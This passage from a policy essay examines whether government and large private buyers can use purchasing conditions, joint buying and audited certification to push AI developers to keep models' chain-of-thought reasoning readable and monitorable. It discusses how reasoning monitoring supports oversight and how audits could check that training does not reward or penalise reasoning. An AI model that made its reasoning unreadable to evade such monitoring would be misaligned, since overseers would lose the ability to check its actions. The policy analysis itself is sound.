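Frontier AI has few suppliers, which makes buyer-driven norms easier to spread in some ways. A government could negotiate with every major American developer in a few weeks, whereas Energy Star had to persuade hundreds of computer manufacturers to redesign thousands of products. Each developer's base model also serves many products and customers, so a change in how the developer trains it would reach people who had never heard of the purchasing rule.

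But a supplier with few competitors can also refuse a condition more easily. If one of five developers refuses, the government loses a fifth of its possible suppliers and perhaps the best model. It can credibly threaten to exclude that developer only if agencies can manage without its product. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contracts over two clauses, and some agencies were reportedly deploying its next model within weeks.

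Agencies also weakened their bargaining position by accepting AI for $1, since a developer loses almost no revenue when a $1 contract ends. Tech Policy Press's *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* argues that such deals increase the industry's power over government.

A single holdout could do more harm than in the environmental cases. A computer manufacturer gained almost nothing over its rivals by leaving out sleep mode, but an AI developer that switched to much more efficient reasoning that humans can't read could take its rivals' customers, and those rivals might have to switch too. A purchasing rule might not reach that developer. Brundage and colleagues note that some frontier developers don't sell to government, and that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build very advanced AI, doesn't prioritise selling products to anyone.

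Concentration among developers therefore helps buyers when a practice is cheap to adopt, because developers have little reason to refuse it. When a practice is expensive, having few negotiations matters much less than each developer's power to refuse.

### Arguments about federal buying

Supporters of using procurement for AI safety often use cybersecurity as a precedent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because the US government is a major customer, its cybersecurity framework became the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. Tillipman cites FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. It began as guidance, became a requirement in practice for selling to agencies, and was later written into law.

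Cybersecurity is a useful precedent for frontier AI because both involve supplier practices that customers can't easily see. But private customers had their own strong reasons to want secure software, and these accounts don't measure how much the federal rules added. The process can also be slow. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors took years to roll out, partly because industry lobbied against it.

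Brundage and colleagues see procurement as a middle way between regulating the whole industry and doing nothing. They recommend requiring audits particularly where government uses AI in high-stakes fields such as health and defence. They don't expect even strong purchasing rules to deal fully with the risks.

The main objection is that the government may use its purchasing power to ask for fewer safeguards. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a proposed federal contract clause under which an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's own policies. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) accepts that governments often have good reason to pursue policy goals through procurement, but opposes using it to undermine AI safety. The proposed clause concerns refusals, so a developer could accept it without interfering with the model's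 reasoning. But it would make a developer doubt that the government would keep paying for safer training.

Private buyers also must see a standard before they can copy it. Universities could ask for EPEAT computers because the register was public. A presidential order of June 2026 instead set up a classified benchmark for deciding which frontier models need special handling, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. A week later, according to Tillipman, the press reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. The order mainly concerns cyber capabilities, but private buyers couldn't copy a secret standard for training either.

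*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* raises a further concern about rules that work at first. If purchasing conditions held back unreadable reasoning for a few years and then collapsed, developers might suddenly apply huge amounts of compute to the newly allowed designs. Capabilities could then jump more abruptly and dangerously than if there had been no rule. This concern is speculative and applies only to burdensome restrictions, since a developer gains little by breaking a rule that is easy to follow.

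### Designs that might transfer

Several governments could buy on the same terms. Suppose five governments each provided 1 percent of a developer's revenue, at a margin of 50 percent. Acting together would raise the highest compliance cost the developer would accept to keep their business from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of its revenue. Developers could face one audit instead of five, and a new president could not cancel the whole arrangement. But the governments would have to agree on what they wanted, and joint buying would not by itself make it cheaper for a developer to comply for all customers than to make a separate version for governments. The closest environmental precedent is the Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder, which Belgian and Irish public bodies adopted without buying jointly.

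Large private buyers could have more effect. Businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, so customers providing 4 percent of that revenue would pass the 3 percent threshold in the illustration. Companies that let AI agents act on their own systems have some reason to care about monitoring a model's reasoning, because OpenAI found that this works far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. But so far, large customers mostly ask about data security, and many can't see the full reasoning.

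Government can pass a condition down through its contractors. A 2026 Department of Energy clause on political neutrality in AI applies to subcontractors at every level, according to Tillipman, and a clause on audited training could do the same. Insurers are a less promising route. Brundage and colleagues want public contracts to require explicit cover for AI risks, but they expect insurance to work better for risks from using AI than for the much less certain risks from developing it.

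Official grading of private auditors looks the most suitable, because the government doesn't have to be a large customer of the developers, though auditors do have to value its approval. When Britain graded five timber certification schemes in 2004, two that fell short changed their rules within nine months. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Tillipman suggests publishing a common testing method, accrediting outside assessors and keeping only the details of threats classified.

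To verify that a developer does not reward or penalize a model's reasoning during training, the grading criteria could require auditors to choose which training episodes they examine, just as Energy Star does not let manufacturers choose which units are retested. Auditors would also have to test whether changing the reasoning changes the reward. The grading body should repeat some audits itself to avoid relying only on documents, because Britain's assessors read the timber certification schemes' documents but did not check any forests.

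Auditors' independence would be harder to secure. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, and the developer would usually pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that funders look for other ways to pay for audits. British timber schemes also had an established business to protect when the government graded them, whereas AI auditors have less to lose until insurers or private customers ask for approved audits.

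Agencies could begin by giving audited developers extra points in bids, as Dutch public buyers do with the Ladder, so that they would not have to threaten to go without a model they need. Tillipman notes that such a preference can change suppliers' behaviour before any requirement exists, and can later become a requirement. The preference would do little on a $1 contract, so agencies would have to offer enough paid work to make the points worth winning.
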